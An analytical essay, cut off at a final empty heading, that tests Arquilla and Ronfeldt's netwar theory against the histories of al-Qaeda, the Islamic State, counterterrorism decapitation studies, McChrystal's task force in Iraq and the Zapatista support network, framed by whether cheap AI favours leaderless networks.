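# Does Cheap AI Favour Leaderless Networks over States and Firms?

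## What did netwar theory claim?

Netwar means conflict and crime, short of war, in which the participants organise as networks instead of under a chain of command. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt coined the term in 1992 while working at RAND, a California research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Over the next nine years they built a theory around it. They predicted that email, mobile phones and the internet would strengthen loosely connected groups, many of them leaderless, against states and other organisations that run on orders. These groups ranged from terrorists and drug smugglers to human rights campaigners.

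A similar question has now come up about artificial intelligence (AI). Cheap AI gives small groups labour and skills that once required a large payroll, but it gives governments and companies the same things. How Arquilla and Ronfeldt's older prediction fared offers some guidance, provided we are clear about what they claimed.

### Hierarchies, markets and networks

A hierarchy is an organisation with a chain of command and a recognised authority that settles disputes. Armies, tax offices and most firms are hierarchies. In a market, buyers and sellers trade at a price and owe each other nothing once the goods and money have changed hands. A network, as the term is used here, is a set of actors who cooperate repeatedly towards common goals although no central authority can command them. Suppose a furniture maker needs table legs. She can tell an employee to make them, buy them from whoever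 is cheapest that week, or go to a neighbouring workshop with which she has traded favours for years. She has no authority over the neighbour, and their arrangement lasts because each expects the other to return favours.

The sociologist Walter Powell argued in *Neither Market nor Hierarchy* (1990) that arrangements like the neighbour's are a form of organisation in their own right, drawing his examples from craft and high-technology industries. Ronfeldt extended the idea beyond business in *Tribes, Institutions, Markets, Networks* (1996). He argued that societies have added four forms in turn: tribes, hierarchical institutions, markets and now networks. Each does something that the others do badly. Hierarchies can raise armies and enforce laws but handle complicated exchange poorly, which is why markets gradually took over the running of trade from monarchies. He was less sure what networks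 do best. He guessed that it was solving the social problems that states and markets had left unsolved, and he put question marks beside several of the entries for networks in his comparison of the four forms.

Ronfeldt and Arquilla (2001), in *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future*, tried to give the word "network" a stricter meaning than it usually has. To decide whether a group is a network, the analyst should ask whether its members know that they belong to it and are committed to acting together. Sharing a communications system is not enough, and a web of acquaintances may not qualify either.

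Networks also differ in shape. Arquilla and Ronfeldt, in *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)* (2001), took three shapes from earlier research on organisations. In a chain, goods or messages pass along a line of contacts, as on a smuggling route, and a person at one end can reach the other only through everyone in between. In a hub network, members deal with each other through one central member, as in a franchise. In an all-channel network, every member can communicate directly with every other. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's example is a group of militant peace organisations working together. Real groups mix these shapes. A criminal syndicate, for example, might have a small council whose members all talk to each other, and use chains to move its goods.

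A network's shape affects how well it survives an attack. Removing one person from a chain cuts off its two ends from each other, and removing the hub from a hub network cuts off all the remaining members from one another. An all-channel network of fifty that loses a member still connects the other forty-nine. Arquilla and Ronfeldt attached great importance to the all-channel shape because ideally it has no headquarters or single leader for an opponent to strike. The pure form is rare, though. Two of their favourite cases, the support network of the Zapatista rebels in Mexico and the Seattle protests of 1999, had a few key hubs with many less connected groups around them. Ronfeldt and Arquilla noted that such networks withstand shocks well unless an opponent removes a key hub.

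### Why cheaper communication should help networks most

The all-channel shape had always been the hardest to organise and keep going, partly because it needs so much communication. In a chain of command of fifty people, everyone except the person at the top has one superior, which makes 49 links. In an all-channel network of the same size, each person is linked to the 49 others, which makes 1,225 links (50 × 49 / 2, since each link joins two people). In general, a group of n people needs n − 1 links for a chain of command and n(n − 1)/2 for an all-channel network.

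If keeping one link open costs $10 a month in calls, postage and travel, the hierarchy pays $490 and the network pays $12,250, and few groups would choose the network. If the price falls to ten cents, the hierarchy pays $4.90 and the network pays $122.50. The network still costs 25 times as much, but the gap has shrunk from $11,760 to less than $118, and a group may be willing to pay that for its members' independence and for having no leader whom an enemy can remove. Size still counts against the network, because doubling the group to a hundred people raises the number of links to 99 in the chain of command and 4,950 in the all-channel network.

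Links are only part of the cost of cooperating. Economists call the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms and enforcing them transaction costs. Ronald Coase used this idea in the 1930s to explain why firms exist. He argued that when negotiating a new bargain for every task costs too much, it makes sense to hire people and tell them what to do.

By that reasoning networks look like a poor choice, and Ronfeldt listed the usual charges against them. They have high transaction costs, need dense communication and depend on trust. They attract free-riders, who take the benefits and leave the work to others, and they decide slowly because all the members want their say. Ronfeldt thought that information technology was easing these deficiencies. That is easy to believe for some of them, since email makes it easier to find partners and consult them, but it is hard to see why it would make strangers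 more trustworthy or free-riders more diligent. His explanation covers how scattered people can consult and coordinate over long distances with better information, and it leaves the problem of trust largely unsolved.

### From cheap links to a shift of power

Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993), in *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, began by arguing that information technology causes problems for large institutions because it erodes hierarchies, crosses borders, often spreads power to smaller actors and lets those actors work together at a distance. They called its effect on fighting between armies "cyberwar" and its effect on conflict between and within societies "netwar". At that time, netwar mainly meant a struggle over what a population knows and believes, and governments could wage it too. One of their examples was the United States broadcasting Radio and TV Martí to Cuba.

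Three years later the emphasis had moved to organisation. *The Advent of Netwar* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1996) says the antagonists in a netwar resemble sprawling "leaderless" networks more than tight-knit hierarchies. The change matters for any test of the theory, because a government propaganda campaign would count as netwar under the first definition and mostly would not under the second.

In *A New Epoch—and Spectrum—of Conflict* (1997), Arquilla and Ronfeldt argue that the information revolution strengthens networks, especially all-channel ones, and makes it harder for hierarchies to operate. Because small non-state groups can organise themselves into networks more readily than states can, they argue, power moves towards those groups, and networks wage a growing share of conflicts. Whoever masters the network form stands to gain major advantages.

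An important claim of netwar theory was that non-state groups would adopt networks before states did. Ronfeldt and Arquilla argued that respectable actors are so embedded in existing organisations that they are slow to try a new form, while outlaws are freer to do so. As precedents, they cited the prominence of conquering chieftains in the early rise of hierarchy, and of pirates, smugglers and monopolists in the early spread of markets. But hierarchies later developed into states with professional administrations, and markets came to depend on laws that states enforce. If networks follow the same course, the outlaws' advantage will be temporary.

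A network's favoured tactic is "swarming", in which many small units converge on a target from several directions, strike, scatter and prepare to strike again. The units may be fighters, or activists who block road junctions or flood an office with emails. Drug smugglers do something similar when they break a large load into small packets and send them across a border at the same time. In defence, a network benefits from having many members who can replace one another. An opponent usually finds only parts of the network, and may wrongly conclude that it has destroyed the whole.

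Arquilla and Ronfeldt also saw a difficulty in how states divide problems among agencies, giving war to soldiers and crime to police. A group that is partly criminal and partly political, with members in several countries, does not fit any one agency's job, so none can take charge of it.

### What a network needs besides technology

Arquilla and Ronfeldt put considerable effort into correcting readers who thought netwar meant hacking. Technology was only one of five things they thought a strong network needs, along with a suitable organisational shape, a shared story, a doctrine, and personal ties among the members. Because nobody can order members to stay, they need a convincing story about who they are and why the effort is worth making. Instead of orders, they follow a doctrine, a set of principles they have absorbed well enough to act on without asking anyone. The network also needs the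 means for dense communication, though its members need not use them constantly, and for a secret group constant use would be foolish.

In 1992 Louis Beam, an American right-wing extremist, set out the best-known doctrine of this kind, which he called "leaderless resistance". Individuals and small groups, or "phantom cells", would act independently and never report to a headquarters or a single leader. They would get their information from newspapers, leaflets and computers, and each cell would decide how to respond. Only the movement as a whole was leaderless, since each cell of about eight people was to have its own leader. By the late 1990s practice had shifted further, to "lone wolves" who carried out bombings seemingly on their own initiative.

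Beam's approach did not need the 1,225 links calculated earlier, because if everyone reads the same leaflet and draws the same conclusion, nobody has to call anybody. But the cells cannot adjust to each other or combine their strength, and cells that never cooperate are hardly a network. Ronfeldt and Arquilla considered leaderless resistance only a partial step towards a doctrine for netwar, because it did not cover how dispersed units should fight together.

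Ronfeldt and Arquilla's model of a peaceful netwar was the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It had no central headquarters, and its national campaigns worked independently while keeping each other constantly informed. Its members started it using telephones and faxes and turned to the internet only in the mid-1990s. The campaign brought in some governments as partners, so it was hardly a victory of a network over states in general. Jody Williams, the organiser who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, said that trust was the most important element in political work, and hard to rebuild once lost. Ronfeldt and Arquilla saw trust and loyalty as one of the key weaknesses of networks, which they wrote have more difficulty instilling and enforcing loyalty than clans and hierarchies do.

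Arquilla and Ronfeldt cautioned that netwar can be low-tech. The Somali warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid evaded capture and directed his forces with runners and drum codes, and the Chechen fighters who beat the Russian army in 1994–1996 relied heavily on runners and ham radio. These examples weaken the causal argument more than they seem to have noticed. If runners and drums are enough, netwar does not require cheap communication, which at most makes it easier and spreads it over longer distances. Aidid is also an odd example because, by their own description, he kept full command of his men, and a leaderless network has no such commander.

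The other caution is that events in the "real world" usually decide a conflict, whatever happens online. For example, when war resumed in Chechnya in 1999, Russian forces had improved and Moscow had persuaded much of the world that it was fighting terrorists. The Russians eventually drove the Chechens back into the southern mountains.

### What states could do about it

Arquilla and Ronfeldt wrote largely for officials, and advised them that "it takes networks to fight networks". They called this effort counternetwar. In *Networks and Netwars*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2001) called it crucial for police forces, armies and intelligence agencies to share information and plan together across departments and borders, as their opponents already did. They thought it neither possible nor desirable for governments to abolish their hierarchies. They wanted a hybrid, in which a core authority remains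 strong enough to make the agencies cooperate.

*In Athena's Camp* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1997) predicted that states and professional militaries would be slow to reorganise as networks, resisting the change but making it in the end. Four years later Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought states might have to suffer some sharp setbacks first, and counted al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 as one. Their advice that states adopt networks is slightly at odds with their prediction that networks would gain power at states' expense. If a state can learn to network, the advantage belongs to whoever learns best, and a rich state with a large staff and its own communications agencies is a plausible candidate.

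Ronfeldt and Arquilla wrote, in a single sentence, that "information-age dictatorships" might arise by using the new technologies skilfully for political command and control. Ronfeldt had already written that new kinds of authoritarian and totalitarian regimes might appear. Neither remark changed the theory's main claim that the information revolution is bad for hierarchies, but a dictatorship that uses computers to watch its subjects is a hierarchy that the information revolution has made stronger.

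### Three claims that evidence can test

By 2001 Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought that networks were ahead. They listed ten prominent netwars from 1994 to 2000 and scored five as substantial successes, three as limited successes, one as undecided and one as a failure. This is thin evidence, because they picked cases that had made the front page, which leaves out networks that the police break up in their first month. They also had no matching list of hierarchical groups for comparison. The failure (the second Chechen war) and the undecided case (the campaign for democracy in Burma) were the two that they singled out as contests with authoritarian governments willing to use substantial force. They drew attention to this themselves, and warned against "touting" netwar as an earlier writer had touted guerrilla war.

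A better test has to separate three claims that often appear together in these writings. One is that networked conflict becomes more common. In 1996 Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought that netwar might be the dominant mode of societal conflict in the 21st century. *Advent of Netwar* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1999) explained that small groups that had been isolated could now link up and act jointly. The claim is about the form of conflict, not its total amount, since they had said in 1997 that more or less conflict would not define the new epoch. One would test it by checking whether the share of armed groups, protest movements and illegal markets that organise as networks has risen.

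Netwar theory also claimed that networks win more often. The 1997 text predicts that traditional hierarchies "will lose many battles as well as entire wars" to networked opponents. Testing this requires comparing networked groups with hierarchical ones that faced similar opponents, including groups that lost. The claim could easily be false even if networked campaigns are becoming more common. When campaigns become easier to start, people start weak ones that they would once have abandoned at the planning stage, so the number of networked campaigns rises while the proportion that succeed falls.

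The most sweeping claim is that states lose control overall, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt did not make it. In 1993 they denied that the state was "even potentially obsolete", though some writers in the 1990s were announcing the end of the nation-state, and talk of power "migrating" to non-state actors can sound like agreement. Ronfeldt expected the state to do fewer things and do them with more strength, as had happened when merchants took over trade from the crown and then paid taxes on the proceeds. Testing the claim requires evidence about state capacity, meaning a state's ability to carry out its decisions, including whether it can still collect taxes, enforce its laws and provide services. Counting won and lost netwars will not settle it, because a government can lose several fights with networks in a decade and still end the decade collecting more tax, and knowing more about its citizens,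 than at the start.

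## How did clandestine armed networks fare against states?

Al-Qaeda was largely a hierarchy when it carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, although it looked at the time like the best available evidence that networks could beat states. With a few hundred men, it had killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States in one morning. Osama bin Laden led it with a council of advisers, and committees under them dealt with military affairs, finance, religion and publicity. Local groups proposed attacks to the council, which chose a few and supplied money and training. Al-Qaeda's leaders closely supervised both the 11 September attacks and the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa.

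Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008) used this history in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* to challenge the claim that networks win more often. They argued that al-Qaeda did its worst damage as a hierarchy, became a network only because it had lost its base in Afghanistan, and then performed poorly. They were writing seven years after that loss, and we now have eighteen more years of evidence.

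### Al-Qaeda's branches

After the American invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001, al-Qaeda survived by taking on branches, many of them existing local groups whose leaders swore loyalty to it. It had branches in Iraq from 2004, North Africa from 2007, Yemen from 2009 and Somalia from 2012. By 2025 UN monitors put the central organisation at 30 to 60 members in Afghanistan, and its de facto chief, Sayf al-Adl, had lived for years in Iran. Al-Shabaab in Somalia, meanwhile, had between 10,000 and 18,000 fighters, the Yemeni branch had 2,000 to 3,000, and JNIM, the branch in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, had about 6,000. Annahar's *From 500 Fighters to a Global Network* gives the UN monitors' total as about 25,000 potential fighters, up from about 500 before September 2001.

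The fiftyfold increase was not a victory for leaderless networks, because the branches that grew have leaders. JNIM is a clear example. According to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), it put one man in charge of eastern Burkina Faso, with orders to expand into five neighbouring countries, and named another as its emir for Benin. In September 2025 JNIM began to block fuel deliveries to Bamako, Mali's capital, and its fighters destroyed hundreds of tankers. It moved men there from Burkina Faso, where the pace of its attacks then dropped, which indicates that someone was directing them. JNIM also behaves like a small state. Arab News' *Al Qaeda-linked militants curb their brutality in seized Malian territory* (2026) reports that in the village of Poutchi, the militants summon the men to the mosque every few months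 to collect tax on crops and cattle, and later hand out food and medicine to the poor.

Al-Qaeda is now better described as a loose network of hierarchies with a weak centre. UN monitors told the Security Council that the senior leadership was cohesive but isolated, and that many of the rank and file were unhappy with al-Adl. Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, a summary of the monitors' next findings, reports that the leadership was still marginalised in mid-2026 and that al-Qaeda's strength in Afghanistan was unchanged. The flow of money has also reversed. Before 2001 the centre gave local groups their seed money, but in 2026 UN monitors traced a ransom of about $50 million from JNIM to al-Qaeda's senior leadership, according to *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026), a podcast from FDD, a Washington research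 institute. Lewis (2026), in *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says*, reported that the same money had helped to pay for JNIM's advances across West Africa.

Those advances came against states that already had little capacity. The monitors judged in early 2026 that JNIM was unlikely to overrun Bamako soon, because it could not occupy the city. It has since launched a major offensive with a separatist movement, and on 30 November 2026 it claimed three attacks on army positions, as allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) records. Al-Qaeda has achieved little against strong states. As of September 2025, analysts knew of no plot in the West that it had directed or inspired since December 2019, when a Saudi officer in touch with its Yemeni branch opened fire at a US naval base in Florida.

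### The Islamic State builds a hierarchy and loses it

The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, and al-Qaeda disowned it in early 2014. That June it captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, and declared a caliphate. Tankel, Cragin and colleagues write in *Policy Roundtable*, a 2018 exchange among terrorism researchers, that the group ran its territory in a highly centralised way. By 2015 it had a formal drone unit with its own resources. It could fund affiliates abroad or withhold money from them, and decide which of them might use its name.

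Territory made Islamic State strong, but it also gave the group's enemies something to retake. The group lost Mosul in July 2017, its fighters fled Raqqa that October, and its last patch of Syrian territory fell in 2019. R. Kim Cragin found that attacks outside its territories that it had directed, assisted or inspired also fell, by 30 per cent between December 2016 and December 2017. If those attackers had been independent of the centre, the loss of Mosul and Raqqa should have made less difference to them.

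The group survives as a dispersed underground. UN monitors estimated in early 2026 that it had about 3,000 fighters in Syria and Iraq, with cells in every Syrian province, and attributed at least 129 attacks in Syria to it between June and November 2025. It often left attacks unclaimed to hide how active it was. In Iraq, its attacks were at an all-time low. It had lost four of nine provincial leaders and five of seven branch heads there, and was finding senior posts increasingly hard to fill. Its West African branch was far busier, with more than 500 attacks between January and October 2025. In August 2026, a UN official told the Security Council that the group's leaders had become less able to direct operations centrally but that the group remained resilient. By then it had lost two deputy leaders, and about two-thirds of both movements' fighters were in Africa, according to the UN count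 that FDD cites.

Garofalo (2026), in *25 Years After 9/11*, calls the present pattern "distributed capability", in contrast to the concentrated capability of al-Qaeda in 2001 and the caliphate in 2014. The phrase fits, but both groups were forced to disperse, and neither has since matched what it did when it was concentrated.

### Did the centre still matter?

In 2008 the terrorism scholars Marc Sageman and Bruce Hoffman disagreed publicly about how far this process had gone. Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in *Leaderless Jihad* that al-Qaeda proper had ceased to function as an organisation, and that the main danger to the West now came from groups of friends who radicalised one another, drew their ideas from the internet and acted without orders. Hoffman replied in *Foreign Affairs* that this was a myth, citing American and British intelligence assessments that al-Qaeda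 was still planning and commanding operations from the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The dispute affected whether governments would put their money into local policing, as Sageman's view implied, or into finding the leaders, as Hoffman's did.

Hoffman had the better case on the facts of 2008. In 2009 the FBI stopped men whom al-Qaeda had trained in Pakistan from bombing the New York subway. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones treated the London bombings of 2005 as the work of an independent cell, but documents that German police seized in 2011 appear to include an account by Rashid Rauf, a British al-Qaeda planner in Pakistan, of how he had prepared the bombers' leader and kept in touch with him. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, another contributor to the 2018 exchange, argued that analysts repeatedly underrate the leaders of jihadist groups. He noted that al-Qaeda turned down a proposal to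 adopt a leaderless model in November 2002, when it was at its weakest.

Sageman came closer to being right later on, since al-Qaeda's core now appears marginal. But armed organisations with commanders replaced it, and leaderless cells did not take over even in attacks on distant countries. Cragin found that the Islamic State's leaders directed 55 per cent of its attacks abroad between 2015 and 2017 and inspired another 37 per cent, or 273 attacks, without directing them. The group's online propaganda was then at its height, and conditions for a leaderless movement were about as good as they have ever been.

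Cheap communication helped headquarters supervise lone attackers from a distance, whereas netwar theory had expected it to help members of a network consult one another. In July 2016 Mohammad Daleel, who meant to bomb a concert in Ansbach, Germany, lost his nerve when he saw the security. He was exchanging encrypted messages, minute by minute, with an Islamic State handler on another continent, who told him to forget the festival and walk into a restaurant. Daleel blew himself up at a wine bar and injured fifteen people. Gartenstein-Ross thinks he would very likely have given up without the handler.

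### Six weaknesses

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones set aside members' beliefs and personalities to study the effects of the network form itself. They chose famous networks from the history of terrorism, insurgency and organised crime rather than a random sample. These networks had attracted attention because they had been fairly successful. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argued that this made them hard cases for their own position, since the most successful networks should best display the advantages of the form.

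A network can be slow to find information. A hierarchy can keep a central file, but a member of a network asks his contacts, who ask theirs, until someone knows the answer or they give up. Secrecy slows the search further, because members of an illegal group deliberately learn little about each other's work.

The Quebec Liberation Front, or FLQ, fought for an independent Quebec. It presented itself as one disciplined organisation but consisted of scattered cells, each a group of friends and relatives, with no leadership above them. In October 1970 the Liberation cell kidnapped a British diplomat. The Chenier cell, which seems to have known little about the plan, then kidnapped Pierre Laporte, Quebec's labour minister. The Liberation cell, taken by surprise, announced that the FLQ would free both men if the authorities met two of its demands. The Chenier cell insisted that they meet every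 demand or Laporte would die. Contact between the cells got harder as they went deeper into hiding, Laporte's captors killed him, and the FLQ lost its popular support.

The cells had not been feuding beforehand, so Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones blame the network's structure. They expect the objection that mobile phones and the internet would prevent such confusion today, and answer that police monitor both. The case itself provides a better answer. A phone call might have stopped the second kidnapping, but once the two cells had stated their terms in public, each could read what the other wanted. They still lacked anyone entitled to decide between them, and easier communication would not have changed that.

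The second weakness is poor decision-making, especially excessive risk-taking. Cells can act independently, and nobody weighs a local operation against the interests of the whole network. In small secret groups, people who fear expulsion or worse keep their doubts to themselves. In Montreal, police spent two years seizing a drug network's shipments but otherwise left the network alone so that they could gather evidence. The traffickers blamed each other, and those who had lost a shipment grew more reckless in trying to recover their standing instead of asking how the police kept finding the drugs. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones admit that fear of punishment could have the same effect in a hierarchy, but think that people with secure positions would stay calmer. This is doubtful, because positions in criminal hierarchies are often insecure.

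Networks also find it hard to grow, because recruiting strangers is risky. In one sample of Italy's Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, 70 per cent of recruits already had a friend inside. Sageman found that at least 75 per cent of the jihadists he studied had earlier ties of family or friendship. Merging with like-minded groups is quicker but brings in people with other ideas. The militants who assassinated President Anwar al-Sadat of Egypt in 1981 belonged to a coalition that was about a year old. Its local leaders disagreed about whether to strike at all, and the plotters told some of them only hours ahead to avoid leaks. They were unprepared for the arrests that followed. The state crushed their uprising in days and put more than 300 of them on trial. Relying on personal ties also makes it hard to adapt, because a man cannot drop his brother as easily as a firm can drop a bad supplier.

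Loose networks also had trouble with quarrels and with distance between members. ETA, the Basque separatist group, began as a loose movement and splintered repeatedly over the use of violence, while Shining Path, a Peruvian insurgency under a single powerful leader, Abimael Guzmán, held together. In West Germany in the 1970s, left-wing terrorists tended to organise as hierarchies with a clear division of labour, and they met face to face in the universities. They rarely betrayed each other under interrogation. The right-wing groups were small, scattered and often short-lived. Police routinely infiltrated them, and their members often informed on one another.

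Even in security, where networks would be expected to do best because removing one cell does not expose the rest, somebody still has to check the recruits. Some Italian groups of the 1970s let local squads bring in whole circles of supporters without vetting, and state agents got in with them. Several of these groups, including the Red Brigades, became more centralised as a result. The men who bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 were inspired by al-Qaeda but had no secure link to it, so they looked for weapons and recruits among people who included police informants. Three of their thirteen bombs failed to explode, and one of these led to arrests within days.

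The last weakness is that clandestine networks learn poorly. Bomb recipes from the internet are often too vague to use, and people learn such skills best from an expert in a training camp, which a hunted network cannot keep open. The men who bombed Casablanca in 2003 had trained on weekend camping trips, and only one of their devices caused mass casualties. Even when members see a mistake, nobody can impose a remedy. In the 1880s the Berlin police kept arresting the couriers who smuggled *Freiheit*, a banned anarchist newspaper, into Germany. Viktor Dave, an anarchist in London, proposed giving the job to a small commission of trusted people. Rival leaders on the continent objected that a centre in London would make them more vulnerable. No one was in charge, so the smuggling arrangements stayed the same and the arrests continued.

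### What the chosen examples can prove

This evidence shows that the weaknesses are real, but not how common they are or that hierarchies suffer from them less. The networks were famous, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones picked out an episode in each that went wrong, and a critic could compile a similar list for armies and police forces. Arquilla and Ronfeldt also worked from prominent cases and reached the opposite conclusion.

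A second difficulty is that groups often disperse because a state is hunting them. Al-Qaeda's plots after 2001 may have been amateurish more because of the hunt than because of its network form, and the article cannot separate the two effects. The German comparison between student radicals and neo-Nazis handles this better because both faced the same police, although the two groups differed in many other ways. Hierarchies were vulnerable too. Shining Path, the model of cohesion, declined steeply after Peruvian police captured its leader, Guzmán, in 1992.

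Their forecast has a mixed record too. They expected a dispersed al-Qaeda to lose its ability to mount complex attacks, and in the West it largely has. They also suggested that it might attract fewer recruits without a central base, but its African branches have proved that wrong. Their more modest conclusion, that a network structure helps a group survive but makes it harder for its members to act together, has held up best.

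### Control or security

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains why a group cannot simply have both control and secrecy. Leaders want a certain amount of violence against certain targets, and they want their money spent on it. Recruits may want more violence, different targets, or some of the money. To control recruits, leaders need orders, reports, receipts and meetings, any of which can lead the police to the rest of the group. In 1999, for example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote to a cell in Yemen to complain about its bookkeeping.

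Each clandestine group has to balance control against security. When a state hunts a group harder, control becomes more dangerous, so the leaders loosen it. The group becomes safer, but also more wasteful and more likely to do things that damage its cause. Shapiro thought al-Qaeda made this trade after 2001, giving up operational control and financial efficiency to survive. Its leaders struggled to restrain its Iraqi branch. In 2005 al-Zawahiri wrote to the branch's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, urging him to stop alienating ordinary Muslims with attacks on Shia civilians and filmed killings, but Zarqawi carried on.

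This explains the evidence better than the claim that either form is superior. It also implies that the effect of cheap communication depends on how well the state can listen in, because a network can direct a man in Ansbach at little risk if its messages are secure, but a tapped phone call can expose the whole cell.

### Killing the leaders

Statistical studies have not found that killing leaders destroys hierarchies but barely affects networks, as we would expect if networks survive because they have no leader. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a state killed or captured a leader. These groups were no more likely to collapse than groups whose leaders had been left alone, and older, larger and religious groups were especially unlikely to collapse. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) followed 207 groups from 1970 to 2008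 and found that losing a leader made a group considerably more likely to end. The effect was largest in a group's first year, halved within about ten years, and had almost disappeared by twenty.

In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston compared successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns. States may target the strongest groups, or those already losing, so comparing targeted groups with others could mislead. Johnston reasoned that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, which makes the failed attempts a fairer comparison. Success made it more likely that the government would win and that insurgent attacks would fall.

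Some of the disagreement arises because studies ask different questions, since a group can carry out fewer attacks without ceasing to exist. They broadly agree that young groups are fragile and old ones are not. Jordan's *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014) later offered a reason: groups survive when they have a bureaucracy and the support of a community. Bureaucracy, a feature of hierarchies, gives a group rules and defined posts that a successor can fill. Al-Qaeda survived the US killings of bin Laden in 2011 and al-Zawahiri in 2022, and by then it had more than twenty years of institutions and relationships behind it. The Islamic State in Iraq has lost most of its branch heads, and it is not yet clear how many qualified replacements its shrunken underground can supply.

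### Did a network beat al-Qaeda in Iraq?

The best-known attempt by a state to follow the advice to form networks took place in Iraq. In 2003 General Stanley McChrystal took over the US Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most secret American commando units. His force won nearly every raid but was losing the campaign. By his account in *Team of Teams* (2015), commandos, analysts and intelligence agencies worked separately and guarded what they knew. Documents and phones seized in a raid could sit in bags until the people they pointed to had moved on.

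McChrystal brought the units and agencies together in one open headquarters at Balad, north of Baghdad. He sent some of his best people to other agencies as liaison officers, and swapped staff between teams so that each team had a friend in the next. A daily video conference, open to almost everyone involved, eventually drew thousands of participants. He also let lower-ranking officers decide on raids that had once needed his approval. The aim was to analyse the information from one raid quickly enough to launch the next, if possible on the same night. The force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, with only a modest increase in staff.

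McChrystal kept the chain of command, and his soldiers still had to obey him. He had no such authority over the CIA and the FBI, so he had to rely on trust and favours to work with them, as members of a network do. The result was close to the hybrid that Arquilla and Ronfeldt had recommended.

It is unclear whether the raids defeated al-Qaeda in Iraq. Iraq's worst months of violence came after the raids had reached 300 a month and US forces had killed Zarqawi in June 2006. Violence fell only from the middle of 2007, after two other changes. Sunni tribes around Ramadi had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq from September 2006, and their revolt spread until about 100,000 men were serving in local guard units, most of them paid by the United States. The United States had also sent some 30,000 extra troops, the "surge", during the first half of 2007. Tankel and colleagues credit the surge and the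 tribal revolt for the group's decline and do not mention the raids.

Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Shapiro tested these explanations in *Testing the Surge* (2012), using declassified records of violent incidents and interviews with 70 officers who had served there. They concluded that neither the revolt nor the extra troops would have been enough alone. Tribes had tried to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq before, and the group had killed or intimidated those who did. The later revolt lasted because enough American soldiers were now nearby to protect it.

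The raids may well have helped by removing experienced men who would otherwise have gone after the tribal leaders. Nobody can say how much, since there is no comparable part of Iraq where the tribes revolted without the raids. But the timing makes it hard to believe that the raids were enough on their own. The reorganisation shows that a rich state can learn to work as a network within about two years, which weakens the idea that only outlaws can organise this way. The defeat of al-Qaeda in Iraq owed at least as much to soldiers holding ground and to the group's cruelty towards the people it lived among as to the raids. After American troops left at the end of 2011, the survivors rebuilt the group into the Islamic State.

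## How did leaderless protest movements fare?

Arquilla and Ronfeldt built much of their theory on a peasant uprising in southern Mexico. On 1 January 1994, one or two thousand fighters of the Zapatista National Liberation Army (EZLN), most of them Maya villagers, seized San Cristóbal de las Casas and five smaller towns in Chiapas. They declared war on the government and promised to march on the capital. The government told the public that it faced about 200 people with vague demands. It raised its forces in the state from 2,000 to about 12,000 and attacked by land and air. The rebels soon retreated into the hills and forests.

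The rebels had also invited foreign observers, who came in large numbers. *The Zapatista "Social Netwar" in Mexico* (Ronfeldt, Arquilla and colleagues, 1998) describes how human rights and indigenous rights groups from the United States, Canada and Europe "swarmed" into Mexico City and Chiapas, joined with Mexican groups and demanded a ceasefire. On 12 January, to general surprise, the president halted the offensive and agreed to negotiate.

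### How outsiders restrained the Mexican army

Few Zapatistas had access to the internet. Their spokesman, Subcomandante Marcos, wrote communiqués that couriers took to newspapers, and sympathisers elsewhere translated them and passed them on by email. The groups that received them had spent two or three decades building ties with one another, so they could act without waiting for anyone to organise them. The people they sent to the conflict zone reported torture and executions by the army and police, and the groups kept the world's press interested. This hurt a government that wanted foreign investors to think Mexico stable. Its free trade agreement with the United States and Canada had come into force on the day of the uprising.

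The president also faced pressure from outside the network. About 100,000 people marched for peace in Mexico City on the day of the ceasefire, and a national election was due that August. Events in February 1995 are better evidence of the network's influence. A new president, Ernesto Zedillo, sent the army to arrest the Zapatista leaders and called off the hunt within days, after protests at home and abroad. But the troops kept most of the ground they had taken. In April, the foreign minister said the conflict had become "a war of ink, of written word, a war on the Internet".

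The Zapatistas survived and gained a hearing, but they won little legal change. In 1996 the government signed an agreement on indigenous rights and then declined to enact it, and in 2001 Congress passed a much weaker version. The army confined the rebels to a small part of Chiapas, and by 1998 Ronfeldt and colleagues thought the netwar was past its peak.

The Zapatista movement has lasted, however. Rojas Gómez (2026), in *EZLN's Freedom to Demonstrate Is Guaranteed, Sheinbaum Says*, reported that 1,551 Zapatista delegates reached Mexico City on 30 November 2026 to meet mothers searching for disappeared relatives. According to El Salto's *El movimiento zapatista organiza su gira a la Ciudad de México* (2026), more than 670 organisations, academics, artists and activists in the capital were raising money for the visit and preparing to host it. The Zapatistas still run their own local governments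 in Chiapas. They accuse the authorities of building a highway across their land, and a human rights centre in Chiapas relayed reports of attacks on Zapatista territory on four days in late November.

The EZLN has commanders, and one of them, Subcomandante Moisés, led the convoy of 35 buses. Only the support network around it was leaderless. Armed villagers under orders held the land, and the EZLN's outside supporters made it harder for the state to retake it by force.

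### Seattle and the landmine ban

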